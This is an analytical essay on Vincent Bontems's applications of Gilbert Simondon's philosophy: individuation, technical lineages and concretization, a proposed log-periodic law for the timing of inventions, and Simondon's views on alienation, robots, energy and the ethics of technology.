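# Vincent Bontems's reading of Gilbert Simondon and the Cerisy volume "Gilbert Simondon ou l'invention du futur"

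## Who Simondon and Bontems are, and the ideas the reading starts from

Vincent Bontems is a French philosopher of science and technology at the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energy commission. For more than two decades he has applied the concepts of the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) to engines, space telescopes, quantum theory, energy and artificial intelligence. Simondon held that one understands a thing, whether a crystal, an animal or a machine, by following how it came to be rather than starting from the finished thing. Bontems uses this as a method. To understand a space telescope, for instance, he looks for the family of instruments it descends from and the difficulties that led designers from one arrangement of parts to the next.

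Vincent Bontems puts Simondon's ideas to practical use, which fewer philosophers try to do than comment on them. In his introduction to *Gilbert Simondon ou l'invention du futur*, the proceedings of a 2013 conference at Cerisy-la-Salle in Normandy, Bontems (2016) declines the role of heir to a fixed doctrine and says the contributors are united by their practical use of the concepts to shed light on the future. His posts reflect the same practical interest. According to Polytechnique Insights' *Vincent Bontems*, he is a research director at the CEA and a professor at Paris-Saclay University, edits two series for the publisher Les Belles Lettres, and co-directs a master's programme in technology and innovation management. His applied work covers technological lineages, knowledge management, innovative design and the use of science fiction for prototyping.

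### Two theses and a career in psychology

Simondon came from Saint-Étienne, an industrial town with a large arms and bicycle factory. In *Por que Simondon?*, Bontems (2017) traces Simondon's taste for machines to that setting, to the farm machinery he encountered through his family and to visits to the local mines. In 1944 Simondon entered the École normale supérieure in Paris, where he took courses from the philosophers Jean Hyppolite and Maurice Merleau-Ponty and studied physics, electronics and mineralogy on the side. He left with diplomas in philosophy and psychology. From 1948 he taught at a secondary school in Tours, where he set up a "technology laboratory" in which his pupils even built a television.

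In 1958 Simondon defended two theses. Hyppolite supervised the main one, *L'Individuation à la lumière des notions de forme et d'information*, on how physical, living and psychosocial individuals come to be. Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher of the life sciences, supervised the secondary one, *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques*, on the evolution of machines and their place in culture. The book on machines came out the same year. Thirteen journals of philosophy and the human sciences reviewed it, and it became a standard work in technical education. Hewlett recounts in *About time*, a review of the English translation, that the main thesis fared much worse. Its first two parts appeared in abridged form in 1964, the third part only in 1989, the complete text in 2005, and the English translation in 2020.

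Bontems largely attributes the long neglect of Simondon to his choice of department. The University of Poitiers hired him as a psychologist in 1955. He moved to the Sorbonne in 1963 and two years later held a chair in general and comparative psychology there, "no doubt", Bontems thinks, because the experimental psychologist Paul Fraisse wanted a counterweight to the psychoanalyst who held the other chair. Simondon filled the lecture halls, but his laboratory combined psychology with technology at a time when psychologists were trying to establish their discipline by cutting its ties with philosophy. The laboratory even had an engine in it, which puzzled visitors. In 1968 psychology ceased to be compulsory for philosophy students, from whom his followers had come. His experimentalist colleagues turned to behaviourism and had no patience with encyclopedic ambitions. He coped badly with the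 challenge to professors' authority after the unrest of May 1968, and he fell out with Fraisse. Serious illness overshadowed his life from 1976 on.

This accounts well for what happened after 1968, but less well for the decade before. Simondon then had a good post and well-attended lectures, yet his 1964 book drew almost no response apart from an admiring review by Gilles Deleuze, who took many concepts from it for his own philosophy. Bontems also argues that the success of the book on machines turned Simondon into a specialist, and this seems to explain the earlier neglect better. Teachers cited him on technology, and philosophers ignored his ontology. The publication record must also have mattered. The end of his argument was not yet in print in 1980, and he still had only three published books in 1999, when Combes introduced him to a new public in *Simondon. Individu et collectivité*.

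### Individuation, from the crystal to culture

That argument begins with Simondon's objection that philosophers take the finished individual as given and then look for whatever made it. Hewlett describes the two doctrines Simondon blames. Atomism starts from particles that have always existed, so it doesn't address their origin. Hylomorphism, the Aristotelian view that an individual consists of matter and form, names the two ingredients but doesn't explain how they combine. Simondon wants to start with the process by which an individual comes to be, which he calls *individuation*, and to explain the individual through it.

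The simplest case is a crystal. When hot water saturated with a salt such as alum cools undisturbed, it holds more salt than it can keep dissolved at equilibrium, but no crystals form. This state is *metastable*, meaning that it looks stable but still holds energy for change. If a seed crystal is added, particles from the solution settle on it in the pattern of its structure. Each new layer acts as a seed for the next, so the structure spreads through the liquid. This step-by-step spread, in which each structured region sets off its neighbour, is *transduction*. Bontems draws attention to the scales involved. The potential energy belongs to the solution as a whole and the structure to the molecules, and the two have no common measure until the crystal connects them at a scale in between.

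Before the seed arrives, the liquid is in a *preindividual* state, rich in unresolved potentials, and contains no crystal, not even a hidden one. The individual and its surroundings emerge together from this state, as when the growing crystal changes the liquid around it. Simondon describes the preindividual state as more than unity and more than identity. *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2014) explains that, as a logical consequence, the principle of the excluded middle, by which a thing either has a property or lacks it, holds for finished individuals but not for the preindividual. Individuation does not use up the potential all at once. While some remains, the system stays metastable and can individuate further.

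On this account, biological individuation happens during physical individuation and suspends its completion, rather than adding an ingredient to a crystal. The organism exchanges energy with its surroundings, which delays the moment when its potentials run out. In Bontems's summary, the most evolved animals are those that stay unfinished longest, still able to take in information and rearrange themselves. Psychic life appears in the animals least bound by instinct, and it develops fully only in groups. Among humans, the group brings in the *transindividual*, the collective dimension of meaning and culture that makes people subjects. It is more than relations between already formed individuals, because culture precedes each person and helps to form them. A human subject therefore has a preindividual side, an emotional bond with living nature; an individual side, the unity of body and mind;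 and a transindividual side, through which thoughts and actions enter a culture.

Hewlett thinks Simondon's scheme of individuation works extremely well for anything that lives by exchanging energy with its surroundings, from amoebas to people. But stones, and crystals that have stopped growing, don't live this way. They seem to be individuated and no longer individuating, and Hewlett notes that Simondon never explains how they, or technical objects, fit the scheme. This objection matters for Bontems because he holds that Simondon's philosophy of technology makes no sense without the theory of individuation. He could reply that a single machine need not individuate, because in his account what evolves is a lineage of machines whose successive designs become more tightly integrated ("concretization"). That leaves open whether a lineage individuates in the same sense as a crystal or only by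 analogy, which depends on what Simondon thinks a relation is.

### The realism of relations

Bontems gets his answer from Gaston Bachelard (1884–1962), whom Simons, Rutgeerts and colleagues (2019), in *Gaston Bachelard and Contemporary Philosophy*, rank among the most prominent French philosophers of the first half of the twentieth century. Simondon had planned a thesis on polarity in psychology under him, though the two never worked closely. Bachelard regarded the notion of substance, a thing that simply has its properties, as an "epistemological obstacle", a habit of thought that blocks science. He argued that physicists produce phenomena with instruments, guided by the mathematics of their theories, rather than describing things they find ready-made, and that when they move to another scale, a web of relations replaces the solid object. As early as 1929 he wrote that objects and their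 relations are so entangled that the objects must appear as functions of the relation.

From this Bontems and the philosopher Jean-Hugues Barthélémy derive the *realism of relations*, the postulate that relations are real and prior to the terms they relate. Their joint article, *Relativité et réalité* (Barthélémy and Bontems, 2001), is about this postulate, and Bontems has defended it ever since. Simondon himself writes, "A relation does not spring up between two terms that are already separate individuals". He takes an example from modern physics. A particle's mass seems to belong to the particle alone, yet it varies with velocity, and so with the particle's relation to what surrounds it. Hewlett replies that this shows particles changing, not coming into being, so Simondon still presupposes their existence. Bontems also quotes a further clause of the postulate from the main thesis, that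 a relation between two relations is itself a relation. This clause permits analogy. If the relation between seed and solution resembles the relation between an organism and its milieu, the resemblance is real and not just a figure of speech.

The 2001 article also took up scale relativity, a contemporary physical theory. The article followed directly on *Relativité d'échelle* (2001), a paper by the astrophysicist Laurent Nottale in the same issue of the *Revue de synthèse*. Nottale gives up the assumption that the coordinates of space-time are differentiable, that is, smooth at every scale. Space-time then becomes fractal and depends explicitly on the resolution at which one examines it. Nottale requires the laws of nature to hold at any resolution, much as Einstein required them to hold in any state of motion. The theory appeals to a realist about relations because scale no longer belongs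 to an object taken alone. However, it has not gained general acceptance among physicists, and Bontems and Gingras later studied it as a case of marginal science, isolated from other researchers and at odds with the norms of peer review. Bontems's case for the realism of relations depends little on the theory's success, since in the 2017 essay he argues from Bachelard and quantum mechanics and leaves scale relativity aside.

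In an article on Simondon and Bachelard, Bontems (2019) traces two parts of Simondon's thought to Bachelard. Bachelard treats orders of magnitude as real because knowledge is always approximate, and Simondon's concept of transduction, which links one order of magnitude to another, depends on this view. Bachelard also rejects entities with a permanent identity because they are hard to reconcile with the formalism of quantum mechanics. This allowed Simondon to treat relations as primary and to conceive of a preindividual state that is more than one thing. In *Simondon and Quantum Mechanics* (2019), Bontems and the physicist and philosopher Christian de Ronde bring this idea back into physics to describe how quantum potentialities exist.

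This is persuasive as a history of Simondon's thinking, but incomplete. Margairaz (2013), in *Entre apeiron présocratique et métastabilité thermodynamique*, points out that Simondon refers several times to the presocratic *apeiron*, the boundless, when he introduces the preindividual. As an argument it has a gap, because Bachelard described how physicists work, whereas Simondon makes a claim about what exists. Barthélémy, whom Bontems follows here, describes the conversion of Bachelard's criticism into an "ontogenesis", a theory of how beings arise, which recovers Henri Bergson's philosophy of becoming without its spiritualism. But quantum mechanics alone cannot justify that conversion. The fact that electrons lack a lasting identity implies nothing about animals or engines unless the same pattern of relations occurs there too, so the argument depends mostly on the clause about analogy. Hewlett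 finds a problem here, because if every individuation is transductive, then the processes Simondon calls singular are all of one kind, and the genera and species he wanted to banish return as "physical", "vital", "psychic" and "collective". Hewlett also finds that the preindividual appears much less often in the text than many readers imply, and counts metastability among the less important concepts. Bontems builds on both concepts, so his Simondon is to some extent a selection made with physics in view.

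### The rediscovery and the Atelier Simondon

In Bontems's account, academic interest in Simondon revived with a conference that Gilles Châtelet organised in 1992. Gilbert Hottois published a book on Simondon's idea of technical culture the following year, and Combes then drew in many readers through politics. Admirers of Deleuze wanted to know more about one of his sources, while philosophers of technology, especially Bernard Stiegler, argued that Simondon's work was relevant to their own concerns. Another wave of interest came with Barthélémy, who published two books in 2005, the year the main thesis was first published in full. He gave the first thorough account of how the two theses fit together, and founded the journal *Cahiers Simondon* in 2009. Xavier Guchet and Bontems concentrated on the technological side of Simondon's work. By 2014, some sixty articles a year cited Simondon, according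 to Bontems's rough count in the Web of Science database.

Bontems contributed to the revival partly by founding the Atelier Simondon with the Italian scholar Giovanni Carrozzini. The École normale supérieure hosted this research group from 2008 to 2014. The group brought together researchers and students interested in how Simondon's concepts could be used, and the Cerisy conference grew out of its work.

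Bontems gives three reasons why Simondon matters so much now, though he admits that his own part in the rediscovery biases his answer. First, younger researchers enjoy a philosophy that lets them engage with the present and extend the texts as well as comment on them. Second, Simondon's analogies help scientists, engineers, designers, architects and artists think together, which Bontems calls a new encyclopedism. Third, by putting technology back inside culture, Simondon helps people think about the present crisis of progress, energy and climate without treating technology as an alien force. The first two reasons explain why the work attracts people but don't show that it is true. The third makes a claim about the world that can be checked against particular machines and energy systems.

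Bontems also warns that a "façade" Simondonism, muddled or rigid, could end up breaking the concepts to pieces. The risk is real for a vocabulary applied to subjects as different as crystals and climate policy. The essay offers no rule for telling an analogy that helps explain something from one that is merely decorative, so only the detailed cases can show the difference.

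## How technical objects evolve: lineages, concretization and the rhythm of invention

The value of Simondon's concepts can best be shown with machines, and Bontems (2009) explains these concepts to engineers and English-speaking readers in *Gilbert Simondon's Genetic “Mecanology” and the understanding of laws of technical evolution*. "Genetic mechanology" (the more usual spelling) is the study of machines through the origin and evolution of their families. Bontems presents it with the strong hypothesis that technology has laws of its own and that customer demand does not have a paramount influence on how it evolves.

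### Families of machines

A *technical lineage* is a family of objects that work in the same way, whatever people use them for. Bontems calls the clockwork motor a cousin of the crossbow because both release energy that someone stored by bending a spring. A steam engine turns heat into motion, so it belongs to a different lineage, although people ordinarily group it with clockwork motors and petrol engines because they all drive something. The example comes from Simondon's *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), which also likens the motor of a weight-driven clock to a windlass and an electric clock to a doorbell.

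A lineage begins with an invention that introduces a new way of functioning. The gas engine kept the steam engine's cylinder and piston but moved the fire inside the cylinder, which served as both boiler and furnace. Petrol and diesel engines descend from it. A later object in a lineage need not be better for every purpose. In *Genesis of the Technical Object*, the opening chapter of the 1958 book, Simondon remarks that a 1910 car engine withstands overheating better than a 1956 one, and that old car engines run reliably in fishing boats. The 1956 engine counts as more evolved because its parts depend on one another more closely.

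Shared functioning can't be the whole definition, though. A germanium diode and a vacuum diode both let current through in one direction only. Engineers draw them with the same symbol and can often swap one for the other. Yet Simondon places the vacuum diode nearer to the triode, an amplifying tube, because both work by sending a stream of electrons through a vacuum. Whoever draws the family tree has to choose how closely to describe the functioning, and the tree depends on that choice. Bontems makes such a choice when he treats the move from vacuum tube to transistor to microchip as one lineage replacing another, since only the function stayed the same.

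Bontems also lists Jacques Lafitte, who proposed a science of machines in 1932, among Simondon's main references. This seems to be a mistake. According to *The “mécanologie”*, a history of the field, Simondon learned of Lafitte only in 1968, ten years after publishing the book.

### Concretization and saturation

Simondon calls the earliest object in a lineage *abstract*. Each of its parts does one job, and the designer tries to stop them from disturbing one another. *Concretization* is the evolution from this arrangement to a "concrete" one, in which the parts work together and each serves several functions.

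The cooling fins of an air-cooled engine show how this works. In early engines, the fins on the cylinder head only shed heat. In later engines, they also act as ribs that stiffen the head against gas pressure. A ribbed head can be thinner than a smooth one of equal stiffness, and thin metal lets heat through faster, so the stiffening also improves the cooling. Without the fins, the head would buckle. Simondon admits that a small conflict remains, because the best position for a rib is not quite the best position for a fin, and for him progress means narrowing that gap.

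Bontems reproduces a plate from Simondon's book that shows electronic tubes from 1924 to 1952. The ebonite base shrinks until it disappears, while the working parts grow until they fill the glass. Simondon's text explains the changes inside the tube. In a triode, a hot cathode emits electrons, an anode collects them, and a grid between the two controls the flow. But the grid and anode also form an unwanted capacitor, which can make the tube oscillate by itself. Engineers first compensated for this with extra circuitry outside the tube. Then they inserted a second grid, the screen, between the control grid and the anode to separate them electrically. To let electrons pass, the screen needed a voltage between those of the control grid and the anode, and at that voltage it also accelerated the electrons. Amplification rose from a few tens to about 200.

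The new tube had a new fault, because electrons striking the anode knocked out others that flew back to the screen. Tellegen added a third grid to stop them. Designers can get the same effect without an extra part by lining up the wires of the screen with those of the control grid, and Simondon considers this design more concrete than the three-grid tube. He therefore judges concreteness by how well the parts work together, and counts an added part as progress only if it contributes to how the whole functions.

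Between such reorganisations, engineers gradually improve an object, with better metals or lubrication, until it reaches *saturation*, when improving one aspect of its performance worsens another and only a new overall structure brings progress. In Simondon's example of the X-ray tube, electrons strike a tungsten target, but only about one per cent of their energy becomes X-rays and most of the rest heats the metal. Because the tungsten can melt, the designer has to trade the sharpness of the source against the amount of radiation and its power to penetrate. A rotating target spreads the heat and eases this trade-off. Simondon calls it a minor improvement because the conversion is still wasteful and the tube now needs a safety system, since the target melts almost at once if the rotation fails. He thinks that minor improvements hold back major ones by hiding the real defect.

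Bontems's example of a major improvement is the diesel engine. The first one, he writes, destroyed itself because fuel and air mixed before compression, and the second lasted because they mixed afterwards. Simondon's chapter instead compares the diesel engine with the petrol engine. In a petrol engine, compression heats the mixture of fuel and air, which may detonate, so the builder has to limit the compression. In a diesel engine, the piston compresses only air, which gets so hot that the fuel ignites on entering. Simondon's comparison supports the theory better, because it shows a harmful side effect, the heat of compression, taking on a useful function, while Bontems's shows only the undisputed point that a machine must not destroy itself.

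### The turbine in the pipe

Simondon greatly admired French engineer Jean Guimbal's "bulb" turbine, which Bontems illustrates with a model of the Rance tidal power station. In a hydroelectric plant, moving water turns a turbine, which drives an alternator to generate current. Guimbal's idea was to put the alternator inside the water pipe, in a watertight casing just behind the turbine.

To fit in the pipe, the alternator has to be very small, with its wiring packed so tightly that, without cooling, electrical resistance would produce enough heat to melt the machine. Guimbal filled the casing with oil. As the alternator rotates, it stirs the oil, which carries heat to the casing wall, and the water flowing past the other side takes the heat away. This cooling allows the alternator to be small enough to fit in the pipe, where the water can cool it, so Guimbal had to design it on the assumption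 that the cooling would work.

Both fluids do more than one job. The water drives the turbine and removes the heat, so a stronger flow generates more heat but also carries more away. The oil transports heat and, because a tank keeps it at a higher pressure than the water, also keeps water out of the casing. Together they form the machine's *associated milieu*, the surroundings that a technical object depends on and partly creates by working. A conventional alternator would still work in another building, but Guimbal's would burn out in the open air, so the water is part of the invention and not just the place where it is installed.

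Bontems traces this interest in self-regulation to cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's science of control and feedback, whose ideas Simondon extended to all machines. But Simondon objected to equating self-regulating machines with living beings, because organisms are concrete from the start, while machines only tend toward concreteness.

Bontems also infers that the more concrete a machine is, the better it generally adapts to every environment, because it has integrated its own milieu. The bulb turbine seems to be a counterexample, since Guimbal fitted it so closely to a flooded pipe that it can work nowhere else. Bontems does allow that concretization can lead to "hypertely", or overspecialisation, but judging by the turbine, this looks like a normal consequence of close integration.

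### Components, networks and fashion

A visitor to the power station cannot see Guimbal's solution. For Bontems, the beauty of such a machine appears only to someone who analyses how it works, and he separates it sharply from styling. He takes from Simondon the term *super-historicity* for changes of look and fashion that do not reflect technical progress. Some products seem obsolete when they are only out of fashion, and others hide old workings behind a new exterior. Simondon complains of carmakers who removed the starting crank and advertised its absence as modern, though drivers then depended entirely on the battery.

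Fashion has more influence on industrial objects than on handmade ones. A craftsman makes an object's parts to fit one another, so the object evolves as a whole, whereas a factory assembles it from standard, interchangeable parts. Bontems draws here on a 1961 text in which Simondon argues that technical progress under industry moves to two other levels: the component, which fits many products and circulates all over the world, and the network that distributes it. Manufacturers cater to taste in the finished object, which lies between these levels, at the human scale. Better components can also make a product smaller, as better magnets have done for electric motors since the nineteenth century. But Bontems warns against taking small size itself as the measure of progress, since it may please the user without any reorganisation of the machine.

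This describes a mobile phone rather well, with its standard chips and fashionable case. The example also makes demand harder to exclude than Bontems suggests. Buyers want thin phones with long-lasting batteries, and their purchases pay for work on chips and batteries. Taste at the human scale can therefore affect the components, even if buyers never see them.

With the astrophysicist Vincent Minier, Bontems has also applied the analysis of lineages to the Herschel space observatory, a European infrared telescope launched in 2009. A space telescope suits the method because its builders make only one, nobody chooses it for its looks, and its parts must work together without repairs. But Herschel had no consumers, so the case can't show whether consumers influence technology.

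### A law for the timing of inventions

Bontems describes the progress of an object as an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it nears saturation. An invention starts the next curve. Simondon called this rhythm a "law of relaxation", after processes in which tension builds up gradually and then releases suddenly. A geyser behaves in this way, but it returns to its initial state, whereas a technical crisis leaves a new structure behind. Bontems asks whether the dates of successive inventions follow a mathematical rule, and proposes a *log-periodic* equation. The physicist Didier Sornette had used such models for earthquakes and stock market crashes, and Nottale, whose scale relativity interested Bontems earlier, had applied them with colleagues to biological evolution and economic cycles:

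Tn − Tc = (T0 − Tc) × g^(−n)

T0 is the date of the first event, Tn the date of the nth event after it, and Tc the critical date on which the series converges. Bontems describes the constant g as the ratio Tn+1/Tn, but a ratio of calendar dates would depend on the year in which the calendar starts. *La chronologie du jazz suit-elle une loi log-périodique* (Brissaud, 2007), a study of jazz styles that Bontems cites, correctly defines g as the time between an event and Tc divided by the time between the next event and Tc.

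In a hypothetical lineage, major inventions occur in 1900, 1940, 1960 and 1970. The gaps are 40, 20 and 10 years. Each is half the one before, so g is 2. The next gap should be 5 years, which puts the next invention in 1975, followed by gaps of 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on. The gaps after 1970 add up to 10 years, so the limit Tc falls in 1980. The equation gives the same dates. For example, 1900 is 80 years before the limit, and halving 80 three times gives 10, so the third invention after 1900 comes 10 years before the limit, in 1970.

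The neat fit is partly misleading, because the equation has three adjustable numbers and so fits any three dates with unequal gaps exactly. Only a fourth date begins to test it. Brissaud's fit for jazz is also loose. The styles before the mid-1950s give a critical date of about 1968 and the later ones give about 1932, and Brissaud settles on 1952, give or take four years. Historians of jazz disagree by two or three years about the date of each style, which matters when the gaps are short.

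Someone also has to decide which events to count. Mechanology could help by providing a rule before anyone fits a curve, which is to count only the inventions that reorganise the structure. Bontems does not fit the equation to the tubes or engines he describes. He reports work by others on particle accelerators, as well as Nottale's comparison of technological progress with scientific revolutions, and says that many theoretical problems remain. The law is still a conjecture for technical lineages in general.

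Bontems calls it a tool for foresight (*prospective*), not a rule for prediction. It gives the probable timing of a major change but not its content, and it applies only within a lineage. When one lineage replaces another, engineers select among many possible structures, and their earlier choices limit the later ones. The path looks inevitable only in retrospect, and someone may yet revive an abandoned design. In the invented lineage, a manager might sensibly start looking for new designs before 1975, but would not know which of them would work or sell.

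### Altshuller's method and Simondon's purpose

To show engineers that these ideas are less foreign than they sound, Bontems compares them with TRIZ, a method for solving engineering problems that Genrich Altshuller developed in the Soviet Union. Simondon and Altshuller both held that technical systems evolve mainly by solving internal problems and tend towards a limited number of final types. Neither regarded compromise as real progress. If strengthening a part makes it too heavy, an engineer using TRIZ treats this as a "contradiction" and looks for an arrangement in which the two requirements no longer conflict, as in the ribbed cylinder head. Although the words are almost opposites, Bontems even equates Simondon's "concreteness" with Altshuller's "ideality".

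Altshuller wanted to improve Soviet engineering and industrial organisation, while Simondon wanted people to recognise the cultural value of machines. Simondon judged progress by standards that an engineer working within a budget might find odd. In a 1968 interview he defended heat engines as superior in some respects to electric ones because they work without a network, and recalled how useful steam engines had been to the French Resistance. Bontems remarks on how strange this view is, but it follows from the value Simondon placed on machines that can sustain their own functioning. Bontems concludes with the dilemma that Simondon offers a law of "pure technique", while most people want to understand something less pure. In the same year, Bontems and Ronan Le Roux discussed the objectivity and normativity of Simondon's account in a chapter of a book on technical systems (Hermes, 2009).

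### Whether demand steers technology

The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg disputes the purity of the theory. In *Simondon e o construtivismo* (2015), he wants to keep concretization but join it to social constructivism, the view that social groups shape the design of technologies by deciding what counts as a problem and as a solution. Simondon sets aside use to study functioning, constructivists do the reverse, and Feenberg thinks each misses half the matter. At a given stage, several technically workable designs may be concrete, so the conflict between social demands can decide which one engineers develop.

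Feenberg's best evidence is a forecast that Simondon got wrong. In a course of 1965–66, Simondon dismissed simplified mass-market cameras as a step backwards and admired the Polaroid, which both took and developed pictures. Photography instead advanced through the single-lens reflex, which lets the photographer see through the lens itself and came to serve both amateurs and professionals. Feenberg dates its introduction to 1965, but such cameras had been on sale since the 1930s, which makes Simondon's oversight worse. Feenberg argues that nothing purely technical made the link between optics and chemistry more important than the link between manual and automatic control. He concedes, however, that digital cameras later brought back the Polaroid's advantage of seeing each picture immediately, which fits Bontems's remark about abandoned designs.

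A second example concerns car exhausts. When governments demanded cleaner air, manufacturers added catalytic converters. This was an "abstract" solution because it used a separate part for a separate function. New fuel injection systems then reduced pollution and improved performance at the same time. Feenberg overstates the contrast, since petrol cars still have converters and fuel injection helps the converters work. But the example does show engineers using concretization to solve a problem that came from a social demand.

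Bontems wrote before Feenberg's article appeared, but his text already contains part of an answer to it. He denies only that demand has a "paramount" influence, and he accepts that earlier choices constrain later ones. He also distinguishes invention, which reorganises a machine, from innovation, which increases its value. He could say that the public demanded clean air but that physics and chemistry determined which engines could provide it. Barthélémy also denies that Simondon is a determinist because, he argues, Simondon assigns history no final goal. This doesn't answer Feenberg, because one can reject a final goal and still believe that each machine can develop in only one way.

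Bontems's positive evidence is that tubes and engines appeared in order of increasing concreteness. This is impressive for the tubes, since each new grid corrected a fault in the previous tube. But Simondon chose these lineages knowing how they had turned out, and the success of one lineage doesn't show that no other was possible. His treatment of cars raises a further doubt. He considers air cooling more concrete than cooling with a water pump, yet the typical car of his day had a pump. He explains this by saying that cars can tolerate some abstraction and that social pressures make them unsuited to progress. If concretization is always attributed to internal necessity and its absence to social interference, no history of the car could refute the theory.

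Voss (2024), in *Gilbert Simondon and Different Senses of "Evolution"*, reads the idea of technical evolution as Simondon's attempt to give technology a certain autonomy and dignity. This helps explain why he insisted firmly on internal causes, but he didn't need to exclude demand altogether. He found the fastest progress in aviation and military equipment, where engineers have to save weight and avoid breakdowns because pilots and armies demand it. His examples exclude fashion, such as the chrome and the missing crank. A requirement such as low weight or clean exhaust is different, because engineers can meet it only by changing how the machine works.

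## Machines, culture and artificial intelligence

Simondon wanted people to recognise the cultural value of machines because he thought misunderstanding them harmed people. He called this harm *alienation*, the condition of being cut off from something that is properly one's own. Bontems presents the idea as a reply to a reactionary tradition that blamed the machines themselves.

The tradition goes back to Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*, who wrote in 1931 that the lord of the world was becoming the slave of the machine. Simondon knew it through Manfred Schröter, a Nazi disciple of Spengler, who blamed the ills of the age on the "triumph of the machine". Bontems also includes Ernst Jünger and Martin Heidegger. In Bontems's view, these writers denounced technical progress as dehumanising while presenting it as humanity's inevitable fate. Heidegger fits this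 description only partly, because he saw the danger in a habit of regarding everything as a resource rather than in machines themselves.

### Machines as slaves

Simondon argues that people have enslaved machines, rather than the reverse, and that their own alienation follows from this. A machine can't be wronged as a slave can, so his comparison concerns what societies exclude from culture. In the ancient world, free citizens left much technical work to slaves and didn't regard it as part of culture. Simondon thinks modern societies do something similar when they value a machine only for its usefulness. A machine embodies the thought and gestures of its designers. Someone who sees only a useful thing misses this human content, and so feels like a stranger among human works.

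Treating machines as slaves also encourages people to treat one another as slaves. Simondon calls this outlook "autocratic". It aims to conquer nature, and in it "the machine is a slave used to make other slaves". *Auto-atividade e atividade técnica* (Scarazzati, 2022) links this to Simondon's criticism of hylomorphism. Someone who sees making as imposing form on passive matter already thinks in terms of command, and for Simondon people could dominate one another only because they had first dominated nature in this way.

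Simondon's remedy is a *technical culture*, in which people understand how machines work and give them a recognised place beside art, religion and science. He supports this with a speculative history, which supposes that early humans lived in a "magical" unity with the world that later split into technology and religion. Technology consists of actions that people can detach from one place and repeat in another, while religion preserves the sense of the whole. Art is an attempt to restore the lost balance, and the task of philosophy is to show what each part contributes. On this account, a culture that excludes technology lacks one of the two halves of the original unity.

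Simondon offers no dates or archaeology for this history, but the case for teaching people about machines doesn't depend on it. A more serious difficulty is that the scheme has no political phase, as Bontems acknowledges in his chapter of *French Philosophy of Technology* (Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude Vincent, 2018). He replies that culture as a whole regulates society, so a philosophy that changes the place of machines in culture already has political effects. This reply doesn't explain who would bring about the change or who might resist it.

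### The comparison with Marx

Karl Marx did not blame the machine either. In *Capital* he remarked that workers needed time to learn to attack capital's use of machinery rather than the machinery itself. For Marx, workers are alienated because someone else owns the machines, and therefore owns the product and sets the pace of work.

Simondon thinks there is a deeper cause than ownership. A craftsman's tools extended his body. When machines took over the tools, workers became attendants who fed and watched machines they did not understand. In the 1958 book he adds that bankers are as cut off from machines as workers are, though they may own the factory. Bontems wrote a 2012 article on the comparison between slaves and machines, *Esclaves et machines, même combat !* ("Slaves and machines, same struggle!"), and in the 2018 chapter he likens the rehabilitation of machines to the emancipation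 of slaves.

Work may stay much the same when a factory passes from private to state ownership. The state may want the same output from the same assembly line, and the workers may know no more about the line than before. Herbert Marcuse, who drew on Simondon in 1964, found Simondon's philosophy useful for criticising socialist as well as capitalist productivism.

Simondon's appeal to ignorance can't by itself explain the position of a maintenance engineer who knows every valve in a plant but can be dismissed by its owners tomorrow. It also doesn't explain why people remain ignorant. Manufacturers seal the cases of their products and keep designs secret, and managers divide jobs into steps that anyone can learn in an hour. Marx had already observed that large-scale industry separates science from labour and makes it serve capital. If Marx is right, ownership causes much of the ignorance, and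 Simondon's explanation is incomplete without his.

Bontems comes close to granting this. He writes that productivity has become the only norm for how people relate to their technical surroundings and to one another, and that this norm is not inherent in technology. But if it comes from outside technology, understanding machines won't be enough to remove it. The "mutual emancipation of man and machine" that Bontems (2018) describes as Simondon's aim would also require changing who decides what machines are for.

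### The myth of the robot

Contempt for machines goes together with fear of them. In the introduction to his book on machines, Simondon observes that an educated person would never attribute good or bad intentions to the figures in a painting, yet will talk of machines that threaten humanity. Culture holds two contradictory views of the machine, as a mere assembly of matter and as a robot that may rebel. People then try to prevent the rebellion by keeping machines in servitude, which reinforces their view of machines as mere matter.

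Simondon argues that the robot, meaning the artificial person of fiction with a will of its own, does not exist. In his view, it is no more a machine than a statue is a living being. His claim doesn't cover the robot arms in car factories. He traces the fantasy of the robot to a wish for power. Someone who wants to dominate other people dreams of a machine that could think, will and live in his place, and imagines standing safely behind it.

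This is a good account of the fantasy in which people project feelings onto machines, but it is a poor guide to whether machines are dangerous. A boiler can explode without any hostile intention, and a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal can do harm without hating anyone.

Bontems applied Simondon's ethics of technology to robots in *The respectful machine* (2018). On Simondon's premises, a machine without an inner life cannot feel respect, so any respect has to lie in its design. Simondon's idea of an "open" machine suggests what such a design might be. An open machine can respond to outside information, and it needs people to coordinate it with other machines and interpret between them. People therefore keep an active part in its work, which they do not have with a sealed automatic device.

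### Progress without more power

The wish to dominate also shapes how people think about energy. In *L'énergétique de Simondon : progrès versus puissance*, a chapter of *Gilbert Simondon ou l'invention du futur*, Bontems contrasts technical progress with power and finds that Simondon's treatment of energy does not match economic forecasting.

Simondon's concepts help explain this mismatch. Forecasters work with quantities such as demand, capacity and price. If a country builds ten more power stations of an existing type, capacity rises, but there is no technical progress because the machines haven't changed. Simondon admired Guimbal's turbine for its close integration, not for the amount of electricity it produced. Forecasters can project future consumption, but they can't use that projection to work out how a machine will next be reorganised.

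Bontems's 2018 chapter contains a table of technical values based on Simondon's last classification of machines. Some machines are passive, like a bridge, some transmit movement, and others transmit information. Each kind has one value at the scale of its own structure, another in relation to the fine structure of its material, and a third in relation to the wider environment. The nine values include stability, sensitivity and energetic yield. Yield compares a machine's output with its input, and none of the nine values is total output.

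The effect on the climate still depends on how much fuel people burn, however well designed their engines are. The economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had made coal cheaper to use and so increased its consumption. A well-integrated engine sold by the million could also increase fuel consumption. Judging the consequences of technical progress therefore requires the quantities forecasters use, even if they may be poor measures of the progress itself.

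Simondon turned to some of these consequences in his last article, published in 1983. Bontems explains that it divides the ethics of technology into duties concerning the present, the future and the past. People should reduce pollution now and plan for the exhaustion of energy resources. They should also recover old technologies, either to convert them to new uses or to preserve them as evidence of earlier progress. Together these duties form an ethics of recycling, which continues a line of thought from a 1960 course. In that course, Simondon condemned the discarding of objects that had merely gone out of fashion, and called it an evil rather than just a waste.

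Simondon praised ecologists for seeing humanity as part of the cosmos, but criticised their sometimes dogmatic hostility to technology. Bontems uses this to develop an ecology that covers people's ethical relations with their natural, social and artificial surroundings. He has since developed it further under the name "right technology", paying attention to the scale at which a technology can work.

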